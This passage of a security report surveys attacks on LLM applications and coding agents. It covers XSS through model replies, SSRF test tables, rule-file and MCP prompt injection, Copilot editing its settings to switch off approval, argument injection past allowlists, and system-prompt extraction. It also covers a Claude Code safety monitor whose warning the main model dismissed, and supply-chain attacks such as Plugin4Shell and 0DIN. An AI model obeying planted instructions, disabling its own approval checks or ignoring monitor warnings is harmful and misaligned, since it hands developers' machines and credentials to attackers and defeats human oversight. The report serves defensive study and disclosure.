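The advisory rates the effect on confidentiality as high, on integrity as low and on availability as none. An attacker with full control of the machine could normally do serious damage to all three, so the rating fits stolen secrets better than reliable code execution.

LangChain released the fix in versions 0.3.81 and 1.2.5 in December 2025. According to SentinelOne, the saving functions now wrap any ordinary dictionary that contains `lc` in an escape marker, which the loader later removes. LangChain also changed the loader's defaults so that it creates objects only from classes on an allowlist, does not read environment variables and rejects Jinja2 templates. Those defaults would limit the damage if someone found another way to get a false object past the escaping.

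The advice developers often hear, to load only files their own program wrote, would not have helped here, because the application wrote the file with an attacker's data inside it. For the same reason, a digital signature would have confirmed only that the file came from the application.

An allowlist of classes can also fail if the loader checks an object's name instead of where the object comes from. Haystack used to import any class named in a saved pipeline. deepset's *Haystack 3.0.0* restricts loading to trusted modules and describes a bypass of that restriction. The check compared the beginning of each name with the allowlist, while the loader followed the rest of the name from one attribute to the next. One of Haystack's trusted modules had imported Python's operating-system module, so a name that began with `haystack` could lead to a function that runs shell commands. To fix this,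 the loader now checks which module each object comes from.

### Replies that become script

Web pages mix text with markup and JavaScript, and a browser runs any script it recognises. If a chat application inserts a model's reply into the page as raw HTML, the browser will run any script in the reply as though the application's developer had written it. This flaw is called cross-site scripting. The standard defence is to encode the text before inserting it. For example, the application replaces each `<` with `&lt;`, which the browser displays as a less-than sign instead of treating it as the start of a tag.

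The security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated a flaw of this kind in DeepSeek's chat service, as Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe. His prompt contained markup in Base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits, with an instruction to decode it and return only the result. The encoding would have hidden the script tags from a filter that searched the prompt for them. The chat page displayed the decoded markup as HTML, so the script inside it could read the user's login token and cookies, which an attacker could use to take over the account.

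Someone who types such a prompt into their own chat window attacks only their own account. To reach another person, an attacker can plant the instruction in a document that the victim asks the model to read, or get the application to save the model's output and show it to the victim. For example, if a support system uses a model to summarise customers' messages, a customer could write a message that makes the model put script in the summary. The script would run when an employee opened the ticket. Four of the 41 model-dependent flaws that Ma and colleagues collected involve unsafe display of output.

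A browser normally stops a page's script from opening files on the user's disk or starting programs. But many desktop applications are web pages packaged with a browser engine, often using a framework called Electron, which also includes Node.js. Node.js lets JavaScript read files and start programs. If a developer gives the page direct access to Node.js, script in a model's reply can run commands on the user's computer.

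Electron now blocks a page's direct access to Node.js by default. Developers instead write a bridge, a set of selected functions that any script on the page can call, including one injected by an attacker. A function that saves the current chat to a fixed folder gives an attacker little, but one that runs any command it receives is as dangerous as direct access to Node.js. An agent that starts local tools for its user may well have such a function.

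### How often models relayed an attacker's request

Whether these attacks succeed depends partly on whether the model passes along the attacker's text. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian catalogued eight classic web flaws that an attacker might reach through a model. They based five, including cross-site scripting and template injection, on documented cases and constructed the other three by analogy. They tested one of the constructed cases, server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets a server to contact an address that the attacker cannot reach directly. They did not measure how often models produce harmful script or template syntax.

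The experiment used a purpose-built website, TicketOracle, whose assistant answered questions about concerts. The assistant's only tool fetched any web address the model supplied. The same machine ran an administrative service that accepted only local connections and could list or delete users. In the four direct attacks, the attacker typed a chat request that included the internal address to fetch. In the fifth, the attacker hid the instruction in a concert review, and an ordinary user later asked about that concert.

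Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian ran each attack ten times on seven models in April 2026. The table gives the number of successes out of ten. In the silent change, the service returned an empty response, so the researchers checked its log to see whether the request had arrived.

| Model | Probe a port | Leak user records | Change data | Change data silently | Planted review, basic prompt | Planted review, hardened prompt |
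|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 9 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-oss 120B | 3 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0 | 7 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every row of the basic tests used the same application, so the large differences come from the models. The zeros for GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 are encouraging but are little evidence of how those models would respond to a determined attacker, since the researchers used fairly simple prompts and did not try to improve them. They also ran the ten attempts one after another in a single conversation. A model that has refused once may be more likely to refuse again, so ten refusals in one conversation are weaker evidence than ten refusals in separate conversations.

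The hardened prompt listed the permitted addresses and told the model to refuse all others. It stopped every direct attack. But the planted review succeeded against Llama in all ten attempts with the hardened prompt, compared with six without it. The review included a claim that the list of permitted addresses had grown, and Llama acted on it. The list was only text in the model's context, where other text could contradict it. If the fetching tool had checked addresses in its own code, the review could not have changed the result.

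### Repairs

The fix for templates is to keep the template text in the program's source code and pass in everything else as values. A reviewer can check each place where the program compiles a template to make sure that no outside text, including a model's reply, becomes part of it. If users need to write their own templates, a simpler format is safer. Python's `string.Template`, for instance, replaces names such as `$city` with values and cannot read attributes. LangChain's developers point out that many chat applications don't need templates because they can create message objects directly.

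Saved data should be in a format that contains only data, and the program should choose the class of every object it builds from that data. For model weights, one such format is safetensors, which stores arrays of numbers and some descriptive text. The developer still has to check what the program does with each field after loading. llama-cpp-python's model files also used a data format, but the library ran one of the fields as a template, which caused the flaw. Some XML parsers will open a local file if the document refers to one, so the developer should switch off external entities, the feature that allows this.

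The right encoding for displayed output depends on where the text will appear. Replacing angle brackets protects ordinary page text, but a link that begins with `javascript:` can run script without angle brackets. In a browser, assigning a reply to an element's `textContent` displays it as plain text. Many Markdown converters let raw HTML through, so applications that format replies with Markdown should clean the converted HTML with an allowlist of tags and link types.

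Some applications are meant to run web pages that a model has written, for example to preview a design. Encoding would stop these pages from running. The application can instead show the page in a sandboxed frame loaded from a separate web address, where the script cannot reach the user's login token or a desktop application's bridge.

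## How do attackers make coding agents run shell commands?

A coding agent comes with a tool that runs any command, so an attacker does not need to find a vulnerable call to `eval`. The attacker needs to get text into the model's context and then get a command past any approval prompt. Some attacks depend on the developer having turned approval off. Others misuse a command that needs no approval or make the agent change its own settings.

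### What a coding agent can reach

Coding agents such as Cursor, GitHub Copilot and Claude Code write and test software at a developer's request. All three can edit files and run shell commands, normally with the developer's permissions. A hostile command can therefore read the developer's cloud keys or change code that colleagues will later run.

The agent also reads a lot of text that the developer did not write. GitHub's *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections* describes a user asking Copilot in VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, about a bug report. In response to a tool call from the model, VS Code fetches the report and adds it to the conversation, which already includes relevant project files. Anyone can file a bug report on a public project, so the prompt can now include text written by a stranger. VS Code labels this text as tool output, but the service behind the editor merges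 all the messages into one text before the model reads them.

An attacker can even put an instruction in a file's name. Tenable's *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename* reports that a filename alone could steer Copilot Chat 0.28.0, though not on every attempt.

VS Code asks the developer for approval before it runs sensitive tools, but runs others, such as the one that reads files, without asking. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) sorts the use of coding agents into six levels by what a person still approves. Security changes most at two points on this scale, when the agent starts running commands instead of only proposing code, and when the developer stops approving steps and reviews only the finished result. One product can work at several levels, depending on how the developer uses it.

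### Planted text, with approval switched off

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Your AI, My Shell*, measured the simplest attack, which is to put malicious instructions in a rule file, a project file that tells the agent which coding conventions to follow. Developers often download such files from public collections. The researchers wrote 314 instructions covering 70 techniques from ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attack techniques, and put each one in a rule file. They then asked Cursor or Copilot to reorganise a codebase according to the rules, with automatic approval on, and logged the resulting commands.

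The study produced 2,826 results. When Cursor chose the model automatically, between 66.9% and 84.1% of the attacks succeeded, depending on which of five codebases the agent was working on. The researchers also tested specific models on one codebase. Claude 4 Sonnet ran the attacker's command in 69.1% of tests in Cursor and 52.2% in Copilot. Gemini 2.5 Pro ran it in about three quarters of tests in Cursor (the paper gives both 76.8% and 73.9%) and 41.1% in Copilot. The editor therefore made at least as much difference as the model, and Gemini ran the command more often than Claude in Cursor but less often in Copilot.

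A successful attack did not always cause serious harm. Some of the commands only listed files or settings, which a developer might well have wanted. These "discovery" attacks worked 91.1% of the time in Cursor's automatic mode, compared with 55.6% for attacks that sent data out. The scoring software also counted partial matches with the intended command as successes. Two of the researchers checked 339 results by hand and found the software 99.1% accurate at spotting attacks, and 89.6% of the successes had carried out the full intended action.

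Rule files are also unusually useful to an attacker because the agent is supposed to obey them. An attacker using a planted web page would have to get the model to obey a stranger's text in the same way. The attacker's wording also mattered a lot. In a smaller test with 20 instructions, Cursor ran 15 when the text called the command a mandatory first step and said it was for debugging, but none when the text said only that it was for debugging. How the developer phrased the request made little difference.

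Turning off the terminal would not have fully prevented these attacks. Liu and colleagues also told the agent to write the command into the project's main program and run it. In 277 of 314 cases, the program contained the malicious code, which would run whenever the developer started the program. A developer has little reason to refuse a request to run the project's own program.

### Permitted commands that start other programs

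Asking the user to approve every command is tedious, so many agents have a list of commands that run without approval, usually ones that search or display files. But a familiar command can have little-known options that run other programs. The Go programming language's test command has an option that names another program to run the tests with, and the search tool ripgrep has one that runs a helper program on each file it searches. If the agent checks only the first word of a command, an attacker can use such options to run a program of their choice without approval.

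The security firm Trail of Bits used argument injection, in which an attacker adds harmful options to a permitted command, to run code on three agent platforms that it could not name. The firm's *Prompt injection to RCE in AI agents* (2025) describes this as a common way around human approval. According to SQ Magazine, the permitted commands were `go test`, `git show` and ripgrep. The attack works without shell punctuation, so a filter that looks for semicolons and similar characters will miss it. The agent's developers have to decide which programs and options are safe, or confine the command so that a harmful option does little damage.

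### How Copilot switched off its own approval

In the middle of 2025 several researchers found that Copilot could remove the approval prompt altogether. Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot*, by Johann Rehberger, who also found the flaw in DeepSeek's chat page, gives the order of events for CVE-2025-53773:

1. The attacker plants an instruction in a source file, a web page or a bug report, and the agent reads it.
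2. The agent adds a line to `.vscode/settings.json`, a settings file in the project folder. Copilot could write to project files without asking.
3. The line turns on `chat.tools.autoApprove`, an experimental setting that skips every confirmation. VS Code applies it immediately.
4. The agent runs a terminal command, and no prompt appears.

Rehberger used this to open the calculator on a developer's machine. He also tried writing the instruction in invisible characters. This worked several times but was unreliable, and models often refused to follow the instruction.

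VS Code showed the developer each edit with buttons to keep or undo it, but it had already saved the file. A GitHub researcher used this early save in a different way. Editors start some MCP servers by running a command stored in a settings file, and a planted bug report led Copilot to replace that command. The new command opened the calculator before the researcher could review the change.

Rehberger reported the flaw on 29 June 2025. Microsoft was already tracking it and fixed it in the August security release. GCVE's *CVE-2025-53773* lists Visual Studio 2022 as affected from version 17.14.0 and fixed in 17.14.12. The official record, MITRE's *CVE-2025-53773*, includes a 13 August CISA assessment that found no exploitation. According to GitHub's account from later that month, the agent could no longer edit files outside the project, and a test version of VS Code already asked for confirmation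 before any change to sensitive files such as settings.

In November, Ari Marzouk, a researcher who had found the original flaw in parallel, announced that he had bypassed the first fix. Intruder's *CVE-2025-53773* reproduces his post. Microsoft fixed the bypass, which is tracked as CVE-2025-64660. STAR Labs' *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Code* (2025) rates this second flaw 8 out of 10 for severity and lists no exploitation. Hacktron describes another Copilot flaw, in a tool that checked the path of the file it started from but not the path it wrote to. The agent could pass the check with a harmless file and then write to Git's configuration, which can name programs for Git to run.

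### How Cursor ran a command before anyone could refuse it

Cursor keeps its list of MCP servers in `mcp.json`, and each entry can contain a command that starts the server. *When Public Prompts Turn Into Local Shells* (Abu, 2025) explains how the security group Aim Labs turned this into an attack, CVE-2025-54135. A developer had connected Cursor to Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent read a message that the attacker had posted in a public channel and followed its instructions to "improve" `mcp.json` with a new entry. Cursor saved the suggested edit at once and started every new server without asking, so the command ran before the developer could reject the edit.

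According to MITRE's *Cursor Agent is vulnerable to prompt injection via MCP Special Files* (2025), Cursor asked for approval before changing an existing dotfile (a file whose name begins with a dot, often used for settings) but not before creating a new one. This made a project easier to attack if it had no MCP settings yet.

Aim Labs reported the flaw on 7 July 2025, and Cursor's developers merged a patch the next day. The Hacker News (2025) dates the fixed version, 1.3, to 29 July. MITRE's record lists 1.3.9 as the first safe version, which is the more cautious choice. Tenable describes a related flaw, CVE-2025-54136, in which Cursor did not verify a later change to a configuration.

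Researchers found the same weakness in almost every tool they examined. Marzouk spent six months testing AI code editors and extensions and disclosed more than 30 flaws under the name IDEsaster, 24 of them with CVE numbers. Every product he tested was vulnerable. Tom's Hardware's *Critical flaws found in AI development tools are dubbed an 'IDEsaster'* lists Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI among them. Some of these flaws leak data rather than run commands. Cymulate's *When AI Tools Become the Backdoor* reports settings-file attacks on several vendors' tools and a simpler attack on Windows, where some command-line agents looked for programs in the project folder before the system's own folders. A file with the right name in a downloaded project would run in place of the real program.

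### Takedown: which designs were to blame

In *Takedown* (September 2025), Lee, Kim and colleagues systematically searched eight widely used coding agents for faults of this kind. They kept the agents anonymous while vendors worked on repairs. They intercepted the messages between each agent and its model, read the source code where it was public, and reverse-engineered what they could of the rest. They were able to run arbitrary commands through five agents and steal files from anywhere on the machine through four. The developer never approved a harmful action in these attacks.

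They list 15 security issues, most of which come from decisions made while building the agent. The table shows the main issues and how many agents had each.

| Design choice | Agents | What it allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the approval setting in a project file the agent may edit | 1 | Planted text could switch approval off |
| Letting the agent edit the commands that start MCP servers | 1 | A command ran when the server started |
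| Letting the model decide, by default, whether to ask the developer | 1 | Planted text could tell the model not to ask |
| Switching approval off by default | 1 | Any command ran |
| Failing to split a compound command into all its parts | 6 | A second command could hide behind a harmless one |
| Accepting a command if a permitted name appeared anywhere in it | 1 | A permitted word in a comment was enough |
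| Reading files outside the project without asking | 3 | Planted text could bring keys into the conversation |
| Fetching web addresses without asking | 1 | The address itself could carry stolen data |

Some agents also relied on the model provider to reject requests for tools that the developer had disabled. The OpenAI, Google and xAI interfaces rejected these requests, but Anthropic's did not. The agent can do this check itself because it has the list of permitted tools. Most of the agents also followed symbolic links (files that point to other files) from inside the project to places outside it.

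Each of these faults looks modest alone, and the researchers' main contribution was to combine them. In one agent, a web page led the model to rewrite the project's settings and then use the terminal, as in the Copilot attack. In another, the attacker needed only to put an instruction in a file name in an outside component that the project included. The agent put a listing of every folder into each prompt, so the model read the instruction, and it marked its own command as needing no approval. A third agent read a bug report that asked for a diagram. It fetched a key from the developer's files and wrote it into the address of an image in the diagram. The editor then sent the key to the attacker's server by requesting the image.

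*Takedown* shows that these chains work but not how reliable they are, because it does not report how often the models followed the planted text. The developer also has to start a task that brings the text into the agent's context. But developers routinely look up web pages and open projects, and an attacker who plants text in public can wait for an agent to read it.

### An attacker who controls a connected tool

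*Red-Teaming Coding Agents from a Tool-Invocation Perspective* (Xie, Luo and colleagues, 2025) assumes a stronger attacker, who has persuaded the developer to connect a malicious MCP server. The paper tests attacks on Cursor, Claude Code, Copilot, Windsurf, Cline and Trae.

The researchers first extracted the hidden instructions, or system prompt, from their own copy of each agent. Models usually refuse to recite these, so the researchers offered a tool with an argument called "note", whose description asked for the system prompt. Many models filled it in. This method recovered more of the hidden text than any rival method on 18 of 25 combinations of agent and model. From the text, the researchers learned the name of the agent's terminal tool and the layout of its instructions, which they could then imitate.

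The attack put one false claim in the malicious tool's description and another in its reply. The first was that the agent must call the tool first, to initialise the workspace. The second was that initialisation would be complete once the agent had run one more command, which downloaded and ran a script. The developer had asked only for a maze game. The attack mostly failed when all the text was in the description. Splitting the text worked far better, probably because a model treats a description as documentation but uses a tool's reply to decide what to do next. On the 2025 releases, the split attack worked at least sometimes on every combination. In Cursor, it succeeded in all ten attempts with each of Grok 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and in nine of ten with GPT-5.

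Claude Code used a smaller model to inspect commands as an extra safeguard. In one demonstration, the smaller model correctly flagged the command as an injection, but Claude Code passed this warning to the main model only as advice. The main model, still influenced by the planted text, treated the warning as a false alarm and ran the command. This kind of safeguard can only help if the program around the main model enforces the smaller model's result.

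### Whether the rates have fallen

Xie and colleagues revised their study in 2026 and repeated the attack on newer releases of five of the agents. They could not buy a Copilot subscription at the time. The table shows how many of ten attempts succeeded for selected models, with a dash for combinations they did not test.

| Agent | Sonnet 4.5, old release | Sonnet 4.5, new release | Opus 4.7, new release | GPT-5.5, new release | Gemini 3.1 Pro, new release |
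|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 7 | 0 | 0 | – | – |
| Cursor | 10 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Cline | 10 | 10 | 0 | 2 | 10 |
| Windsurf | 9 | 10 | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| Trae | – | – | – | 0 | 10 |

The success rates of this attack have clearly fallen in Claude Code and Cursor. The columns for Sonnet 4.5 show a drop with the model unchanged, so the improvement came from the agents. Both now show the model only the names of tools at first, not their full descriptions, so the model never sees the lure. Xie and colleagues call this redesign the decisive defence and say that agents without it remain exposed whichever model they use.

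The researchers' own figures don't quite support that. Opus 4.7 never ran the command in Cline or Windsurf, which had no such redesign, so a newer model was enough by itself, at least against this wording. But the protection disappears if the developer picks a different model from the menu, since Gemini 3.1 Pro ran the command every time in three of the four agents where the researchers tried it. Ten attempts is also a small sample, because ten failures in a row are compatible with a true attack success rate of about one in four.

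Other attacks still work on newer agents. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn* reports a working attack, demonstrated in 2026, against Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 or Opus 4.8, and against OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5. The researchers hid instructions in an open-source library and had the agent review it, a job security teams increasingly give to agents. Both agents were in modes that run commands automatically when the AI judges them safe, and the hidden text was written to mislead that judgement. The article gives no success rate, so the result can't be compared with the earlier percentages. But Sonnet 4.6 scored zero in the table above in every agent that offered it, so a zero there does not mean immunity.

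*Your AI, My Shell* reports figures of 41% to 84% for products from mid-2025. No one appears to have repeated the study on current agents, so these figures are a poor guide to the risk in a new release.

### What vendors regard as a flaw

Vendors fixed the Copilot and Cursor flaws within weeks. Two of the 15 issues in *Takedown* received CVE numbers, both for commands that the agent failed to split correctly. Vendors classed some further reports, not among the 15, as intended behaviour and declined to fix them. Lee and colleagues put this down largely to the vendors' rules on what counts as a vulnerability, since in these attacks the user starts the task that brings in the hostile text.

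A reasonable argument for the vendors' position is that building or testing a project runs its code, so a developer who builds or tests a malicious project is at risk with or without an agent. For this reason, VS Code asks whether the developer trusts the project. A developer can open an unfamiliar project in restricted mode, which stops tasks from starting automatically and disables Copilot's chat. Vendors do treat it as a flaw when code runs before the developer has answered. Liu and colleagues cite two such cases, CVE-2025-65099 in Claude Code and CVE-2025-62222 in Copilot.

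The argument applies to a rule file that arrives with a malicious project, but it is much weaker for a bug report or a Slack message. A developer may have good reason to trust the people who maintain a project, but anyone can post in its public bug tracker, and the trust prompt does not distinguish between them. In the Cursor attack, the project could have been entirely the developer's own.

GitHub concedes that it cannot stop models from confusing instructions with data, partly because VS Code works with many models trained by others. Besides more confirmations, it recommends running the agent in a container or on a rented virtual machine. A hostile command could still damage the project and use any credentials the developer put there, but it would not start out on the developer's own computer.

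## How does code that an agent downloads get run?

Setting up a software project meant running other people's code long before coding agents existed. An agent makes this riskier because it often chooses what to download and can run it before the developer has looked at it. In the attacks on Copilot and Cursor, attackers planted text with instructions to run a particular command. In attacks through downloaded code, the agent runs an ordinary command, such as one that installs a package or tests a project, but the attacker has decided what that command does.

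### From download to execution

Developers share reusable code as packages in public registries, mainly npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python, where anyone can publish. An npm package may include an install script, which npm can run during installation. Legitimate packages use these scripts for tasks such as compiling code for the user's machine. But the script has the permissions of whoever started the installation, so a malicious package can steal files even if no program uses it. Checkmarx's *AI fights and more attacks on dev infrastructure* (2026) describes StegaBin, a set of 26 malicious npm packages that ran code during installation to steal credentials and give attackers remote access to the machine.

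Python packages come as source distributions, which can run their own build code during installation, or as wheels, which are already built. Python's installer, pip, only has to unpack a wheel, so the wheel's code normally runs later, when a program imports it. With an agent, the delay may be a few seconds, because an agent usually runs the program that needs a package right after installing it.

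Build and test commands carry the same risk. `npm test` runs whatever command the project's `package.json` file lists under that name, so a developer who lets an agent run `npm test` without approval lets it run any command the project's author puts there. Van Rees (2026), the release manager of the content management system Plone, warned other maintainers about malicious code that reportedly activated when someone built the software, hid among running processes, and stole API keys and browser profiles. The attackers had used a contributor's open login session to create an access token, then waited two months before pushing their code.

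Sometimes a developer only has to open a project for its code to run. Adversa AI's *TrustFall* describes how a cloned repository could run code outside any sandbox after a single keypress, or with no keypress on servers that build and test projects automatically. The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026) reports eight flaws that let a hostile repository run commands through seven coding agents. Four had no patch when the article appeared in September. The flaws involve Git's configuration, which Hacktron's attack on Copilot also used. Cloning a repository doesn't normally copy this configuration, so an attack is more likely to come from a project folder that arrives complete, for example in a zip file.

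Agents also load add-ons such as skills, which are folders of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent reads for a certain kind of task. A plugin can bundle skills with MCP servers and hooks, which are commands that the agent's program runs automatically at set moments, such as the start of a session. The model doesn't choose to run a hook, so training it to refuse harmful requests doesn't protect against a malicious hook.

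In a February 2026 study of nearly 100,000 skills from two public registries, researchers confirmed 157 as malicious, HackerNoob Tips reports. That is about one in 640, counting only confirmed cases. Reviewing an add-on's folder may not be enough. According to Anthropic's *Changelog*, a marketplace entry could once declare a plugin command that pointed outside the plugin's own folder, but Claude Code 2.1.251 rejects such entries.

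### Plugin4Shell: a pin that nobody checked

An attacker can also take over an add-on that people already trust. AIR Security's *Plugin4Shell* cites the company's earlier finding that 925 skills, used by 134,000 agents, could be hijacked through their repositories. AIR Security sells protection against such attacks.

The usual defence is to pin each plugin to a reviewed version. Git identifies each saved version of a project, or commit, by a 40-character hash calculated from its contents and history. A marketplace records the hash of the commit it reviewed, and the agent should install only that commit. Even the plugin's owner should then be unable to change what users receive.

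Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI all failed to check that they had received the right commit. The first three downloaded the repository and ran `git checkout` with the pinned hash. But that command accepts branch names as well as hashes, and it tries branches first. A branch is a movable label for a line of work, and Git lets its owner give it almost any name, including 40 characters that look like a hash. AIR Security describes how a repository owner could use this to reach machines that already had the plugin:

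1. The owner submits a harmless plugin, and the marketplace reviews and pins it.
2. The owner publishes a harmless update, and the marketplace pins the new hash.
3. The owner creates a branch whose name is the new hash, puts malicious code on it and makes it the repository's default branch. The last step matters because cloning creates a local copy of only the default branch.
4. The agent updates its plugins automatically. Git checks out the branch, and the agent records a successful installation of the pinned version.

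Gemini CLI fetched the correct commit and then checked out `FETCH_HEAD`, Git's name for whatever it fetched last. If the repository's default branch was also named `FETCH_HEAD`, Git checked out that branch instead of the fetched commit, with the same result.

AIR Security calls the attack "zero-click", which is fair for step 4 because Claude Code and Codex update plugins automatically by default (Sakis, 2026, *Plugin4Shell*). But the attacker must still control a plugin's repository, and the victim must have installed that plugin. GitHub refuses branch names that look like hashes, so the main version of the attack works only for plugins on other hosts, such as Bitbucket or a company's own Git server, which the agents officially support. However, GitHub's rule does not block a branch called `FETCH_HEAD`.

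The repair is short. As Constantin (2026), in *Plugin4Shell*, explains, the agent has to look up which commit it actually checked out and stop if the hash differs from the pin:

```bash
git checkout "$PIN"
test "$(git rev-parse HEAD)" = "$PIN" || exit 1
```

AIR Security found the flaw in May 2026, told the four vendors in June and published on 17 September. Ten days later, Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) compared AIR Security's account with the vendors' own pages.

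| Agent | Status | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Fixed in 2.1.179 | Released 16 June; Anthropic confirmed the fix on 17 June |
| Codex | Fixed in 0.146.0 | AIR Security verified the fix on 12 August |
| GitHub Copilot | No fix reported | Digital Matters found none in the changelog on 27 September |
| Gemini CLI | No fix planned | Google confirmed on 4 August that it had deprecated the product |

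OpenAI's changelog mentions the new check, but the release notes for Claude Code 2.1.179 do not. Digital Matters found no CVE number for the flaw. A company that decides when to update by reading release notes or scanning for known CVEs could therefore still be running a vulnerable version without knowing it. Sakis, citing The Register, wrote on 21 September that there were no known attacks.

Pinning to a hash is still useful. In March 2026, a group called TeamPCP got into the repositories of Trivy and KICS, two security scanners that many projects run in their automated builds. Most projects referred to a version by a tag, a label such as "v0" that a repository's owner can move. According to Unbearable Tech Tips, the attackers moved 75 of 76 tags for Trivy's main build action and all 91 for KICS to malicious code, which ran at each project's next build and stole its credentials. Builds that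 named a commit by its hash kept using the old code. Phoenix Security's *TeamPCP’s Five-Day Siege* therefore advises projects to pin to verified commits.

### 0DIN: a repository with nothing to find

A careful reviewer could have found the malicious branch in a Plugin4Shell attack, but Mozilla's 0DIN team, which investigates vulnerabilities in AI systems, demonstrated an attack in which the repository contained no malicious code. The demonstration took place on 25 June 2026, according to eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk*.

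OffSeq's *0DIN* describes an attack that begins when a developer asks Claude Code to set up an ordinary-looking project. The agent follows the setup notes until a step fails with an error message that suggests running an initialisation command, which it then runs. The command looks up a record in the domain name system (DNS), which translates names such as example.com into network addresses. Domain owners can also store free text in DNS records, and the attacker has stored an encoded program in this one. The command decodes and runs the program.

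The program opened a reverse shell, a connection from the developer's machine to the attacker's over which the attacker can type commands. Because the developer's machine starts the connection, a firewall that blocks only incoming traffic does not stop it. The attacker gains the developer's own access, which according to Tom's Hardware includes passwords, API keys and browser sessions.

A scan of the repository finds nothing because the harmful program arrives only when the command runs. The attacker can also keep the DNS record harmless during a review and change it afterwards. TechRadar's *Agentic coding tools have access to everything they need for this* reports that network monitoring showed only a normal DNS lookup.

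Code in the project, or in a package it installed, still had to fetch text from a DNS record and execute it. Few legitimate setup scripts need to do this, so a scanner that looked for this pattern rather than for known malware might have flagged it.

A person might well have followed the same error message. Running the command an error suggests is usually the right way to fix a broken installation, so it is hard to train an agent not to do it. An approval prompt might not help, because the developer would see only a routine initialisation command. Telling the agent to be careful may not work either. The Next Web's *Agentjacking* describes a related attack in which agents ran code from a planted error report even after being told to ignore untrusted data.

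### Packages that a model invents

A language model can also pick the wrong package with no attacker involved. It generates package names by predicting plausible text, so it sometimes names a package that doesn't exist. If an agent tries to install it, the registry returns an error and no harm follows. But if an attacker learns which names a model tends to invent and registers one, an agent that later tries to install that name will get the attacker's package.

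*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen et al., 2025) measured how often models name packages that don't exist. In the study, 16 models wrote 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code, which mentioned 2.23 million packages, and 19.7% of those did not exist. The average rate was at least 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, at 3.6%. These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the figures probably overstate the rate for current ones. The figures also come from single replies, whereas an agent that sees the registry's error can look for the right name. But it will get no such error once an attacker has registered the wrong name.

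How often an invented name recurs matters more to an attacker than the overall rate of invented names. When the researchers repeated prompts that had produced invented names, 43% of the names came back in all ten repetitions, while 39% never did. So an attacker could find many names worth registering by asking a model common programming questions.

In 2023, security researcher Bar Lanyado registered an empty package called `huggingface-cli`, a name that several models had recommended for installing a real tool whose package has a different name. The empty package was downloaded more than 30,000 times in three months. People had copied the wrong name into public installation instructions, so a model's mistake can spread to developers who never used the model.

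Better models will not remove the underlying problem, because attackers can also exploit the real packages that models choose. Tencent (2026) warns that attackers can study which packages a model selects in a given situation, then exploit known flaws in those packages or slip malicious code into them. Tencent offers its own plugin that checks the packages an agent chooses before they run.

### What each defence would have stopped

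The table shows how five common defences apply to these cases, assuming that the agent is adding the malicious npm package or the invented name to the project for the first time.

| Defence | StegaBin packages | Moved tags (Trivy, KICS) | Plugin4Shell | 0DIN | Invented name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lockfile | No | No | No | No | No |
| Verified hash | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Install scripts disabled | Yes, at installation | No | No | No | Only delays it |
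| Private mirror of approved code | Yes | If it covers build tools | If it covers plugins | No | Yes |
| No credentials present | Limits theft | Limits theft | Limits theft | Limits theft | Limits theft |

A lockfile records the exact version of every package a project uses, usually with a hash of its contents, so that later installations don't pick up a different version. But when an agent adds a new package, the installer writes it into the lockfile whether or not it is malicious. A lockfile gives more protection if developers prevent the agent from changing it. For example, the command `npm ci` fails if the project asks for a package that isn't in the lockfile, so an agent limited to that command has to ask a person before adding one.

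Hashes have a similar limit. A matching hash shows only that the code is what someone chose earlier, so it doesn't help if that choice was bad. In the 0DIN attack, every file in the repository could have matched its hash.

Install scripts are easy to disable in npm with the `--ignore-scripts` option. Some legitimate packages don't work without their scripts, so developers have to allow those packages individually. The Python equivalent is to have pip install only wheels, not source distributions. Neither setting affects what a package does when the agent runs a program that imports it.

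A private mirror is a company's own copy of a registry that contains only approved packages. It is the best of these defences against invented names, because the installation fails even after an attacker has registered the name publicly. It takes more work to run, since somebody has to approve new packages and agents request many. A mirror that copies everything after a delay takes less work and would still have helped in March, when the exposure windows were about 12 hours for Trivy and four for KICS, according to Phoenix Security. For plugins, the mirror should hold only the files from the reviewed commit, because a full copy of the repository would include the attacker's branch.

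Only the last defence helps against the 0DIN attack, and it does not stop the code from running. If the agent sets up the project on a machine without cloud keys, saved passwords or access to other repositories, the attacker gets a shell on a machine with little worth stealing. But some malicious packages run their code only when a program imports them. Such a package does no harm while it is being installed in the clean environment, but its code runs on the developer's laptop if the developer then starts the program there. The agent therefore has to build, test and run the project in the restricted environment too, and the developer has to keep credentials out of that environment for as long as it contains unreviewed code.

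## Are agents that act by writing code harder to secure than agents with fixed tools?

An agent that acts by writing code is harder to secure than an agent with fixed tools if the code runs in a shell or an ordinary Python interpreter, where it can do far more than the task requires. It may not be harder to secure if the code can only call tools that the developer chose. The program around the agent can then check every call and track where its data came from, which is hard to do with ordinary tool calls.

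### One payment, done both ways

Suppose an accounts clerk asks an agent to pay the latest invoice from a supplier, Harlow Print. With typed tool calls, the model makes three requests, one at a time:

```json
{"name": "get_invoice", "arguments": {"supplier": "Harlow Print"}}
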